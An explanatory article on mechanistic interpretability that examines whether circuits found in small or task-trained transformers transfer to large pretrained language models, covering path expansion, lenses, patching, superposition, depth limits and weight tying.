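# When do circuits found in small, simplified transformers apply to large pretrained language models?

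## Circuits, embeddings and the tests used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a trained network's weights and the numbers that flow through it, and try to recover the procedure that training produced. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Large transformers are hard to study directly because a pretrained model, a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on large amounts of natural text, can have dozens of layers and billions of weights. So researchers often start with a transformer of one or two layers. Sometimes they simplify further and build a small task-trained model, a transformer of a few layers trained from scratch on one artificial task. Much of the literature calls both kinds "toy models".

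*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known early case. It multiplied out the weights of a one-layer transformer until the whole model became a set of tables over tokens. Together, the tables show how an earlier token and the current token affect the score of each possible next token. For example, after "keep … in", the model raises the score of "mind". The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. If one part of the model raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores a three-way relation as a product of two two-way relations. Elhage and colleagues concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained, but they conceded that a single table had about 2.5 billion entries and compared their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression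 or a large database.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and contains a class of component that the one-layer model lacks. Even if the explanation of the one-layer model is entirely correct, what it tells us about GPT-3 depends on transfer, meaning whether a mechanistic finding about one model holds in another model that nobody used to discover it. If mechanisms recur across models, work on small models applies to models nobody has examined. If they do not, each model and each task needs its own investigation, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field still lacks clear principles for telling which findings will generalize.

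The question is difficult partly because we have to decide what must match between models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithm but may encode it differently, from strong universality, where the internal representations also converge. They find better support for weak universality. The evidence for strong universality rests mostly on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

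### From token to prediction

Take the prompt "The capital city of France is", which Rai and colleagues use as an example, and follow its last token, "is".

The model first looks up "is" in the embedding matrix, W_E, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "is" is the same in every sentence, so at this point it contains no information about France. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

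Attention heads move information between positions. Write x_i for the residual stream at the current position and x_j for the stream at an earlier one. A head does two separable things:

- The QK circuit decides where the head looks. It computes a score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j for each position up to and including the current one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to one.
- The OV circuit decides what the head writes once it has looked. It multiplies each x_j by W_O W_V, and the head adds the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j to the stream at position i.

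In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about France into the stream at "is". The separation is useful because, as Elhage and colleagues showed, the head is linear once its attention weights are frozen at their observed values. In a one-layer model, x_j is just an embedding, so multiplying W_E, the head's matrices and the output matrix together gives a table over tokens. At layer 30 of a deeper model, x_j also contains whatever the 29 earlier layers have added.

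An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector into a space typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original width. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts, so the step from "capital" and "France" to "Paris" may well happen there. Because of the nonlinear function, an MLP layer can't be multiplied out the way attention was. This is a serious limitation, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

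Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

x_final = embedding + Σ (attention head outputs) + Σ (MLP outputs)

The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns this vector into one score (a logit) per token. The score for token t is the product of the final vector with the column u_t of W_U that belongs to t:

score(t) = x_final · u_t

Multiplication distributes over addition, so the score is also a sum of contributions from each component. In a made-up example, the embedding contributes 0.2 to the score of "Paris", one attention head 1.5, one MLP layer 2.8 and everything else −0.5, for a total of 4.0. A final softmax converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities.

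These equations leave out normalization. Most transformers apply layer normalization each time a layer reads the stream and again before the unembedding. It subtracts the vector's mean, rescales the result to a standard size, and applies learned weights and a bias. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the rescaling into the neighbouring matrices. Because the rescaling factor depends on the whole vector, the split into contributions is exact for one input with the factor held at its observed value, but only approximate when a researcher changes components.

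A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" use the word more narrowly, for products of matrices inside one attention head. GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. A circuit for naming capital cities would consist of the few heads and layers that matter for that task and the connections between them.

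Many models use one matrix for both W_E and W_U, with W_U set to the transpose of W_E. This is called weight tying, or shared or tied embeddings. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended it after finding that it improved several recurrent language models. Tying also saves parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices make up more than 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small pretrained model that does not tie them. At 2.8 billion parameters, the share is about 9%.

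Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings varies with its size as much as with its developer. Lopardo and colleagues list GPT-2 and Gemma as tied and the whole Pythia family as untied, while Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small Llama-3.2 models as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. GPT-2's tying matters for interpretability because researchers found four of the seven circuits that Rai and colleagues tabulate wholly or partly in GPT-2 Small.

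### Reading a vector before the last layer

The model applies W_U only to the final vector, but nothing stops a researcher from applying it earlier. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 on GPT-2. For a vector h_ℓ at layer ℓ,

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

The result is the score each token would get if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these early scores approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer, which suggests, but does not prove, that the model develops its prediction gradually.

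The logit lens assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at layer 5 as at the last layer, which is not true in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 on the paper's example text. It also systematically favoured some tokens, so that its average output differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

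Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ until the reading matches the model's own final distribution as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens was less biased and predicted better in every model family tested. But some of the translating now happens in a part the researcher added. Readings from either lens are also correlational. They can show that "Paris" is recoverable at layer 8, but not that later layers use it.

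### Removing and replacing parts

Researchers test how a component affects a model's output by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove the component's output and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest method replaces the output with zeros, but later layers may never have received zeros from that component during training, so any damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing what the component does. Replacing the output with its average is less disruptive, but can also give later layers an unfamiliar input. For example, if the outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real output falls.

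Activation patching avoids this by borrowing a real value from another input. It takes three runs:

1. The clean run uses "The capital city of France is", and the researcher stores every component's output.
2. The corrupted run uses "The capital city of Italy is", for which the model predicts "Rome".
3. The patched run repeats the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its value from the corrupted run.

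If the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks in the third run, the component was carrying something the behaviour needed. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, running the Italy prompt and copying in one component's activation from the France run to test how far that component alone brings "Paris" back. The two directions can disagree when several components do the same job, since removing one then changes little. Later components may also compensate for the missing one, which is called self-repair.

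Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it as a whole. They keep its components working normally, replace everything outside it with corrupted values, and ask how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness, which Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, take from the benchmark MIB:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(model) − m(corrupted))

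Here m is any measure of performance on the task, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". If m is 4.0 for the full model, −2.0 when every component is corrupted, and 2.8 when only the circuit works normally, faithfulness is (2.8 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the corrupted model and the full one. Faithfulness can exceed 1. It would be 1.1 if the circuit alone scored 4.6, because the components outside the circuit had on balance been lowering the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome". Both m(circuit) and m(corrupted) depend on what replaces the missing components, so comparing two published figures means little unless the researchers used the same replacement.

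A circuit can also score high on faithfulness because it includes nearly all of the model. Researchers therefore also test whether each part of the circuit is needed (minimality) and whether the circuit leaves out parts the model uses (completeness). According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

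### What differs between the two kinds of model

All these tools can be run on both a two-layer model and a large one, but the two models usually differ in at least eight ways at once.

| Condition | Small task-trained model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One or two layers, sometimes a few more | 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, 96 in GPT-3 |
| Width of the residual stream | Hundreds of dimensions or fewer | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
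| MLP layers | Often absent | Present, with most of the parameters |
| Normalization | Sometimes absent | Present at every layer |
| Weight tying | The researcher's choice | Varies by family and size |
| Vocabulary | A small set of symbols | About 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, over 250,000 in BLOOM |
| Syntax | One fixed format | Natural text of every kind |
| Training | One task | Next-token prediction, which rewards many skills at once |

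Toy models vary widely in how closely they resemble large language models. The one-layer model of Elhage and colleagues has no MLPs, but it learned from natural text, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and typically 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each. A model trained only on sums in a fixed notation is further from GPT-2 in nearly every respect. Large models have also moved away from the textbook transformer design. Barez and colleagues note that Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention and gated MLPs, and that DeepSeek-V3 replaces the standard MLP block with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of many smaller networks.

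With so many differences between the models, a failed comparison is hard to interpret. If a circuit from a small model is missing from GPT-2, the cause could be depth, the MLPs, or the thousands of other things GPT-2 had to learn. Even with only two settings per condition, there are 256 combinations, and a typical comparison tests two of them. A successful comparison is more informative because the mechanism still appears after all the changes together, but it doesn't show which changes might have broken the mechanism.

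### Two uses of small models

Small models serve two purposes, and transfer matters differently for each.

One use of small models is to test interpretability methods, which doesn't require their circuits to transfer to large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do, and validating the descriptions. It lists "model organisms", networks studied much as biologists study fruit flies, as an aid to validation. When researchers already know how a small model works, they can check whether patching or a lens recovers the known answer. Failing this test is good reason to doubt a method, but the test is easy, and passing it doesn't show that the method will work on other models. The logit lens, for example, worked on GPT-2 but broke down on GPT-Neo.

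The other use treats the small model as a source of claims about large ones, so it depends on whether findings transfer. Elhage and colleagues looked for patterns that would apply to larger models and reported one, the induction head. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. They reported that large models also form many induction heads, through the same basic combination of two heads. But they estimated that attention-only analysis could account for less than a third of a large model's parameters, because MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters and many attention heads interact with those layers.

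## Why depth and width make a transformer harder to read

Researchers may fail to find a small model's circuit in a large model for two reasons. The large model may run the same algorithm, but through so many interacting parts that researchers can't pick it out. Or it may run a different algorithm, perhaps one that a two-layer model is too small to implement. Better tools help only in the first case. Depth and width contribute to both problems, which are easy to mistake for each other.

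### Counting the paths through a model

Elhage and colleagues got their tables for the one-layer model from a piece of algebra they call path expansion. Take an attention-only transformer without normalization and freeze its attention weights, so that each head is a linear operation on the residual stream. Write E for the embedding step, U for the unembedding step, and h₁ and h₂ for the operations of two heads in a single layer. The layer keeps what was in the stream and adds both heads' outputs, so it acts as (1 + h₁ + h₂), where 1 means "leave the stream as it is". Multiplying out gives

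scores = U (1 + h₁ + h₂) E = UE + Uh₁E + Uh₂E

Each of the three terms is a path from the input tokens to the output scores. The direct path, UE, skips the heads, so it depends only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found that it often represents word pairs that don't follow from general grammar rules, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The other two paths go through one head each.

A second layer adds another bracket to the product. With 12 heads per layer, each bracket has 13 terms, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 paths: the direct one, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. In general, L layers of H heads give (1 + H)^L paths. GPT-2 Small without its MLPs has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

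Nobody can interpret that many paths one by one, but the number that matter may be much smaller. Nearly all the paths are long, because 12 of the 13 options at each layer go through a head. The average path passes through about 11 heads, and only 9,649 paths pass through two or fewer. If the long paths contribute little, a researcher can ignore almost all the paths.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths through different numbers of attention heads contribute to a two-layer model's predictions. They froze the attention weights and ran the model repeatedly, first allowing only the direct path, then paths through one head, then paths through two, and recorded the prediction error each time. The two-head paths together made only a small difference. The researchers suspected that such paths matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square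 of the number of layers.

Freezing the attention weights also leaves out much of the computation, because those weights depend on earlier layers. With 12 heads in the first layer, each of the two vectors in a second-layer head's QK score is a sum of 13 parts, so each head's score is a sum of 169 terms. By the twelfth layer, each vector has 13¹¹ parts, or about 1.8 trillion.

### How heads build on one another

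A head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. The prompt "The capital city of France is" can illustrate them, though the heads here are invented:

- **Q-composition** changes what a later head looks for. One head could copy "capital" into the stream at "is", and a later head could use it to search for the name of a country.
- **K-composition** changes how a position appears to heads searching for it. One head could mark "France" as coming right after "of", and a later head could find it by that mark. Induction heads rely on K-composition, with an earlier head marking each position with the token before it.
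- **V-composition** changes what a later head moves. If two heads each look one token back, the pair can carry information across two tokens. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, and the two-head paths in the expansion are all of this kind.

A one-layer transformer cannot have any of the three kinds of composition. Its heads run in parallel and read only the embeddings, so no head can use another head's output. Because this limits what the model can compute, better tools would not reveal composition in it. Depth also makes self-repair possible, which makes a deep model harder to interpret whatever algorithm it runs.

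Composition is easy to get wrong even in a two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of one such model showed the second layer drawing on a single first-layer head. They later traced the error to a bug in their own matrix library. In the corrected figure, two of the induction heads also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

Heads may compose less than the counts allow. A head typically reads from and writes to only between a tenth and a hundredth of the residual stream's dimensions, so one head can easily read none of what another writes.

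### Where the exact sum breaks down

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer interrupts path expansion. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and two paths contribute 3 and −2 to the input. The neuron outputs 1. Separately, the paths would have produced 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so there is no unique way to divide the 1 between them.

A single MLP layer can still be analyzed. Elhage and colleagues point out that the input to each neuron expands into paths just as token scores do, and that the last MLP layer's neurons affect the scores linearly, ignoring normalization. The analysis gets harder when one MLP layer feeds another, because the expansion stops at every nonlinear function.

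Normalization can hide a component's effect on a token's score. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), and normalization divides it by its length, 5. A token whose score depends only on the second coordinate gets 4/5 = 0.8. Now consider a component that wrote (3, 0) into the stream. Direct logit attribution, the usual method of splitting a token's score into contributions, keeps the divisor at 5 and gives this component a contribution of zero. But without the component, the vector would be (0, 4), the divisor would be 4 and the score would be 1. The component lowered the score by 0.2 by making the vector longer.

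*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the attributions with the true direct effects for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. They differed by 49% of the average effect size, which is a large error for a method that researchers use routinely.

Baroni and colleagues then removed layer normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Before *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), the available language models without it were tiny. Removing every normalization step at once breaks the model, so they replaced the steps one at a time with a fixed divisor, training the model a little further after each replacement. On filtered text from a large public corpus, the resulting models had a prediction loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with normalization, and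 longer training did not eliminate the difference.

Removing normalization reduced the error in direct logit attribution to exactly zero. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization, so the removal was responsible. Attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation to activation patching, was no more accurate without normalization on 480 prompts, although researchers had often blamed normalization for its errors. The remaining nonlinear parts, the MLPs and the softmax in attention, presumably cause most of those errors. Removing normalization therefore eliminates the attribution error in the last step of the calculation, from components to scores, but leaves the interactions between layers about as hard to approximate as before.

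The edited models also compute some things differently. The edited GPT-2 Medium became overconfident, and a few neurons that had regulated its confidence through normalization stopped having any effect. The edited GPT-2 XL was so overconfident on a handful of unusual sequences that its average loss on the unfiltered corpus exceeded 130, against about 2.4 for the original. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using these models in place of GPT-2. That seems right, because a circuit found in an edited model still has to be shown to exist in the original.

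### More features than dimensions

Width, the number of dimensions in a model's vectors, causes a separate problem. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in its vectors. If a model has more features than dimensions, these directions can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap, which is called superposition.

In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) stores a list of feature values f as x = Wf and reads it back as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For example, with b = 0, the model can represent three features in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5.

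| Active features | Stored vector | Reading before ReLU | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the model recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Whether sharing directions is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If the features are independent, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs when each is active on 1% of them, and on half of inputs when each is active half the time. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) predicts that frequent or important features will get their own directions and rare ones will share.

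Packing in more features causes a different kind of error. When five features are arranged as a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31. A single active feature with value 1 therefore produces false readings of about 0.31 for both its neighbours, and ReLU doesn't remove them because they are positive. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind for this reason. A bias b of about −0.31 could cancel the false readings, but it would also reduce the true reading from 1 to about 0.69.

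Superposition also makes interventions less precise. Suppose a researcher ablates the first of the three features by deleting everything along its direction, the horizontal axis. On an input where only the second feature is active, the second feature's reading drops from 1 to 0.75. Any change in the model's behaviour after the ablation could therefore come from removing the first feature or from unintentionally weakening another.

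A small task-trained model can represent token identity without overlap. If its vocabulary has 20 symbols and its residual stream has 20 or more dimensions, every token can have its own axis. The dot product between any two different tokens is then zero, and a researcher can read one coordinate to learn exactly how much of one token is present. This arrangement is possible, though training may not find it, and the residual stream also needs room for position and copied information. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so its tokens can't all have their own axes. The overlap between any two tokens can be slight (geometry only forces some pair to have a cosine similarity of about 0.04), but each token can overlap with many others.

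The stream has to carry everything the layers write as well as the token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream has carried output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests that earlier work on scaling assumed too little superposition to describe language models well. The stream's width therefore matters relative to the number of things it has to represent, and a small task-trained model has so few that its narrow stream is comparatively wide.

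Superposition may mostly make a model's algorithm harder to see, rather than change it. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that a toy network can compute absolute values on features in superposition, and proposed that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, a small model without superposition and a large model with it could run the same algorithm. This remains a hypothesis for large models, which may also need extra machinery to suppress interference between features. A model with enough dimensions to represent each feature separately would not need that machinery.

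### What extra depth lets a model compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to process an input of any length. This limits which algorithms it can run. For example, the parity task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method goes through the string and flips a bit at each 1, which takes 100 steps for 100 symbols. A transformer with six layers can't carry out those 100 steps in sequence in one pass.

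In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers simulate automata, simple machines that move between a finite number of states as they read symbols. A transformer can compute parity, a two-state automaton, in a single layer. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the string, which amounts to counting the ones, and the MLP works out whether the count is odd. For automata in general, the transformer can treat each symbol as a function from states to states, combine neighbouring functions in pairs, and keep pairing the results until one function covers the whole string. A string of 100 symbols needs seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that such shortcuts, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the string's length, exist for every automaton. For a large class of automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with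 the length.

Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on every automaton. But the parity models did worse when the proportion of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and worse still on longer strings. A recurrent network, which processes the string step by step, kept perfect accuracy. This would be expected if the transformers had learned to count and had rarely seen the unusual counts, although Liu and colleagues did not work out the full circuits.

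High accuracy on the usual inputs therefore doesn't show which algorithm a model has learned. The description "count, then check whether the count is odd" could be correct for the small model but wrong for another model that gives the same answers.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines how much depth a transformer needs for problems such as recognizing regular languages, which is the same kind of problem as running an automaton, and deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of every length, but one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can. For a string of length n, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize any regular language, which is 29 layers for 64 symbols and 33 for 128. Liu's group needed different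 weights for each input length, but Merrill and Sabharwal also gave a version that keeps the same weights and repeats a block of layers more times for longer inputs.

Adding width helps much less than adding depth here. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to multiply long sequences of permutations, a hard case of the same problem, and measured how long a sequence each model could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers. By their fitted lines, a 6-layer model of width 512 can handle about 23 permutations. Doubling its width raises that to about 30, while quadrupling its depth raises it to about 310. These figures come from the best runs at each size, so typical runs may do worse.

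Whether these results matter for transfer depends on the task. If a task needs many steps in sequence, a two-layer model either fails or learns a shortcut, and a deeper model may well do something else. If one or two layers can already solve the task exactly, these results give no particular reason to expect a different algorithm in a deep model, but they don't rule one out, since extra layers make more algorithms possible.

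### How pretrained models use their layers

Deep models may make less use of their layers than they could. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. The late layers still mattered for predicting the current token, so they appear to adjust the final probabilities more or less independently. Most of these results come from only 10 maths problems, but the same pattern appeared in other Llama and Qwen models.

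If that is right, far fewer paths matter than the theoretical count. In a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, if the last six layers read the output of the first six but not each other's, those last six would act as one layer of 72 heads. The count would fall from 2.3 × 10¹³ to 13⁶ × 73, or about 350 million, which is smaller by a factor of 66,000 but still far too many to enumerate.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the same transition in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured where layers switch from mostly erasing information in the stream to mostly strengthening it. On a test of everyday language understanding, the switch came 58% to 69% of the way through the instruction-tuned models, with no clear trend by size. But when they used a measure based on the logit lens, the transition came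 at 79% to 95%, and generally later in larger models. They concede that their measures are unstable, so "a stable fraction of the depth" is at best a rough description of where the transition happens.

Deep models can avoid having weak late layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), a conventionally trained model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while models that gained layers during training kept improving up to the last one. Beyond text, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar weakness in the late layers of most of the protein models it tested.

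Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models do anything new with their extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 28-layer 1.5B model. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, and the researchers concluded that the larger model is probably a stretched-out version of the smaller one. This is some evidence that circuits transfer between pretrained models, but two models can hold the same information at the same relative depth and compute it differently. The result also provides little evidence about two-layer models, because even the smaller model in the comparison has 28 layers.

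They also found no sign that Llama used deeper layers for harder problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. When they trained transformers with 244 million parameters from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers in the four examples they examined. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama mostly failed to produce this. The models used more of their layers on the answer when they did not also have to predict the question, so one possible reason is that a pretrained model has to use capacity on predicting text that is inherently unpredictable. A model trained on a single task may therefore arrange a computation across its layers differently from a pretrained model, even when both have plenty of layers.

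## What changes when input and output embeddings are shared

Depth and width grow with a model, but weight tying is a design choice at any size. Besides saving parameters, it changes what a transformer can predict without using any of its layers, what an attention head must learn to copy a token, and what it means to read an intermediate vector as a token.

### The direct path becomes symmetric

Consider a transformer with no layers at all. It looks up the current token's vector and immediately turns it into scores. Write e_s for the embedding of the current token s and u_t for the column of W_U that belongs to a candidate next token t. The scores form a table, W_E W_U, with one entry for each pair of tokens:

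score(s → t) = e_s · u_t

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that such a model can at best match bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows every other token. Deeper transformers contain the same table as their direct path.

With tied embeddings, u_t equals e_t, so the table becomes W_E W_Eᵀ and each entry becomes e_s · e_t. A dot product is the same in either order, so the entry for "Obama" following "Barack" equals the entry for "Barack" following "Obama", although only the first order is common in English. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of "The", which often follows a full stop but rarely precedes one, and calls tying "wildly unprincipled" for this reason.

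Suppose the vector for "Barack" is (1, 0) and the vector for "Obama" is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1. The direct path then gives these scores:

| Current token | Score of "Barack" | Score of "Obama" |
|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | 1 | 0.6 |
| "Obama" | 0.6 | 1 |

In a tied model, the direct path scores each possible next token by the dot product of its embedding with the current token's embedding. If all embeddings are different unit vectors, the current token gets the highest score, because its dot product with itself is 1 and with any other embedding is less than 1. If the embeddings differ in length, a nearby token with a longer embedding can score higher than the current token, but the token with the longest embedding still scores highest when it is the current token. The direct path therefore tends to favour repeating the current token, which ordinary text rarely does.

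With separate input and output matrices, the table can store the order of a pair without any layers. Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "Barack" and (0, 1) for "Obama", and let the output vectors be (0, −1) for "Barack" and (1, 0) for "Obama". After "Barack", "Obama" scores 1 and "Barack" scores 0. After "Obama", "Barack" scores −1 and "Obama" scores 0.

The symmetry applies to scores, not probabilities, because the softmax compares each score with the other candidates' scores after the same token. Layer normalization makes the scores somewhat less symmetric. For example, its learned bias can raise the score of "The" after every token. But layer normalization can't learn separately for each pair of tokens which order is more likely, so an attention or MLP layer has to do that.

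In the tied example, one MLP neuron is enough to raise the score of "Obama" after "Barack" without raising the score of "Barack" after "Obama". With input weights (0.8, −0.6) and a ReLU activation, the neuron outputs 0.8 on "Barack" and 0 on "Obama". With output weights (−0.5, 1), it adds (−0.4, 0.8) to the residual stream after "Barack", which turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "Obama". "Obama" now scores 1 and "Barack" 0.6. After "Obama", the neuron adds nothing, so "Barack" still scores 0.6. An attention head that attends to the current token could do this too, since its matrix W_O W_V doesn't have to be symmetric.

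This neuron partly erases what it reads, because its input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.89). Elhage and colleagues saw such neurons in their models, along with attention heads that mostly attend to the current token and seem to delete information. They suggested that these components free up room in the residual stream. In a tied model, erasing the current token would also cancel the push towards repeating it. A researcher who finds such a component in a small tied model therefore shouldn't assume that an untied model needs one.

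### What a copying head has to learn

Many attention heads raise the score of whatever token they attend to. If a first-layer head puts all its attention on token s, its direct effect on the score of token t, leaving out normalization, is

u_t · (W_O W_V e_s)

When embeddings are tied, a head can copy most simply by leaving the attended token's vector unchanged. If W_O W_V is the identity matrix, the head adds e_t · e_s, the same table as before, and the attended token usually gains most. In an untied model, the same head would add e_s · u_t, the bigram table, so attending to "Barack" would raise "Obama". To copy, an untied head has to map each token's input vector to something close to that token's output vector. In the untied example above, this map is a clockwise quarter turn, which takes (1, 0) to (0, −1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0).

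| Attended token | Tied, vector unchanged | Untied, vector unchanged | Untied, quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | "Barack" +1, "Obama" +0.6 | "Barack" 0, "Obama" +1 | "Barack" +1, "Obama" 0 |
| "Obama" | "Barack" +0.6, "Obama" +1 | "Barack" −1, "Obama" 0 | "Barack" 0, "Obama" +1 |

A real attention head can't pass on the whole vector unchanged, because it can carry only a small part of the residual stream, at most 64 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Passing on that part unchanged still favours copying if the tokens differ enough within it.

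Untied models do learn to translate between input and output embeddings. Elhage and colleagues' models evidently had separate matrices, since some residual stream dimensions held only embeddings and others only unembeddings, but 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were still mostly copying. They tested for copying using the eigenvalues of the full OV circuit, the token-to-token table that includes both W_E and W_U. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score, and a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They warned that the test isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some token's score when the head attends to that token.

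In an untied model, leaving the embeddings out of the test would give the wrong answer. The quarter turn has eigenvalues i and −i, neither of which is positive, so W_O W_V alone gives no sign of copying, but the full circuit in the example has two eigenvalues of 1, which indicate copying. The shortcut is safer in a tied model because the input and output vectors are the same. Reading a head's output as tokens seems natural there for the same reason.

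But tying also creates an ambiguity. A head may move a token's vector so that later layers can use it as information about the input. The first head of an induction circuit does this when it marks a position with the token before it. If the head writes that information as an ordinary embedding, the unembedding will convert it into a prediction of that token. The same vector then represents both "the previous token was Barack" and "the next token is Barack", and a researcher needs to test which one later layers rely on. This matters, for example, for the two-head model in the next section, because its analysis depends on directions in embedding space.

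In a tied model, a head that copies a token by passing its embedding along would also raise the logits of tokens with similar embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that the nearest neighbours of "run" in six modern models are mostly the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, rather than "running" or "ran". Copying "run" would therefore also raise the logits of " run" and "Run". Tying doesn't cause this clustering, which appears in both tied and untied models.

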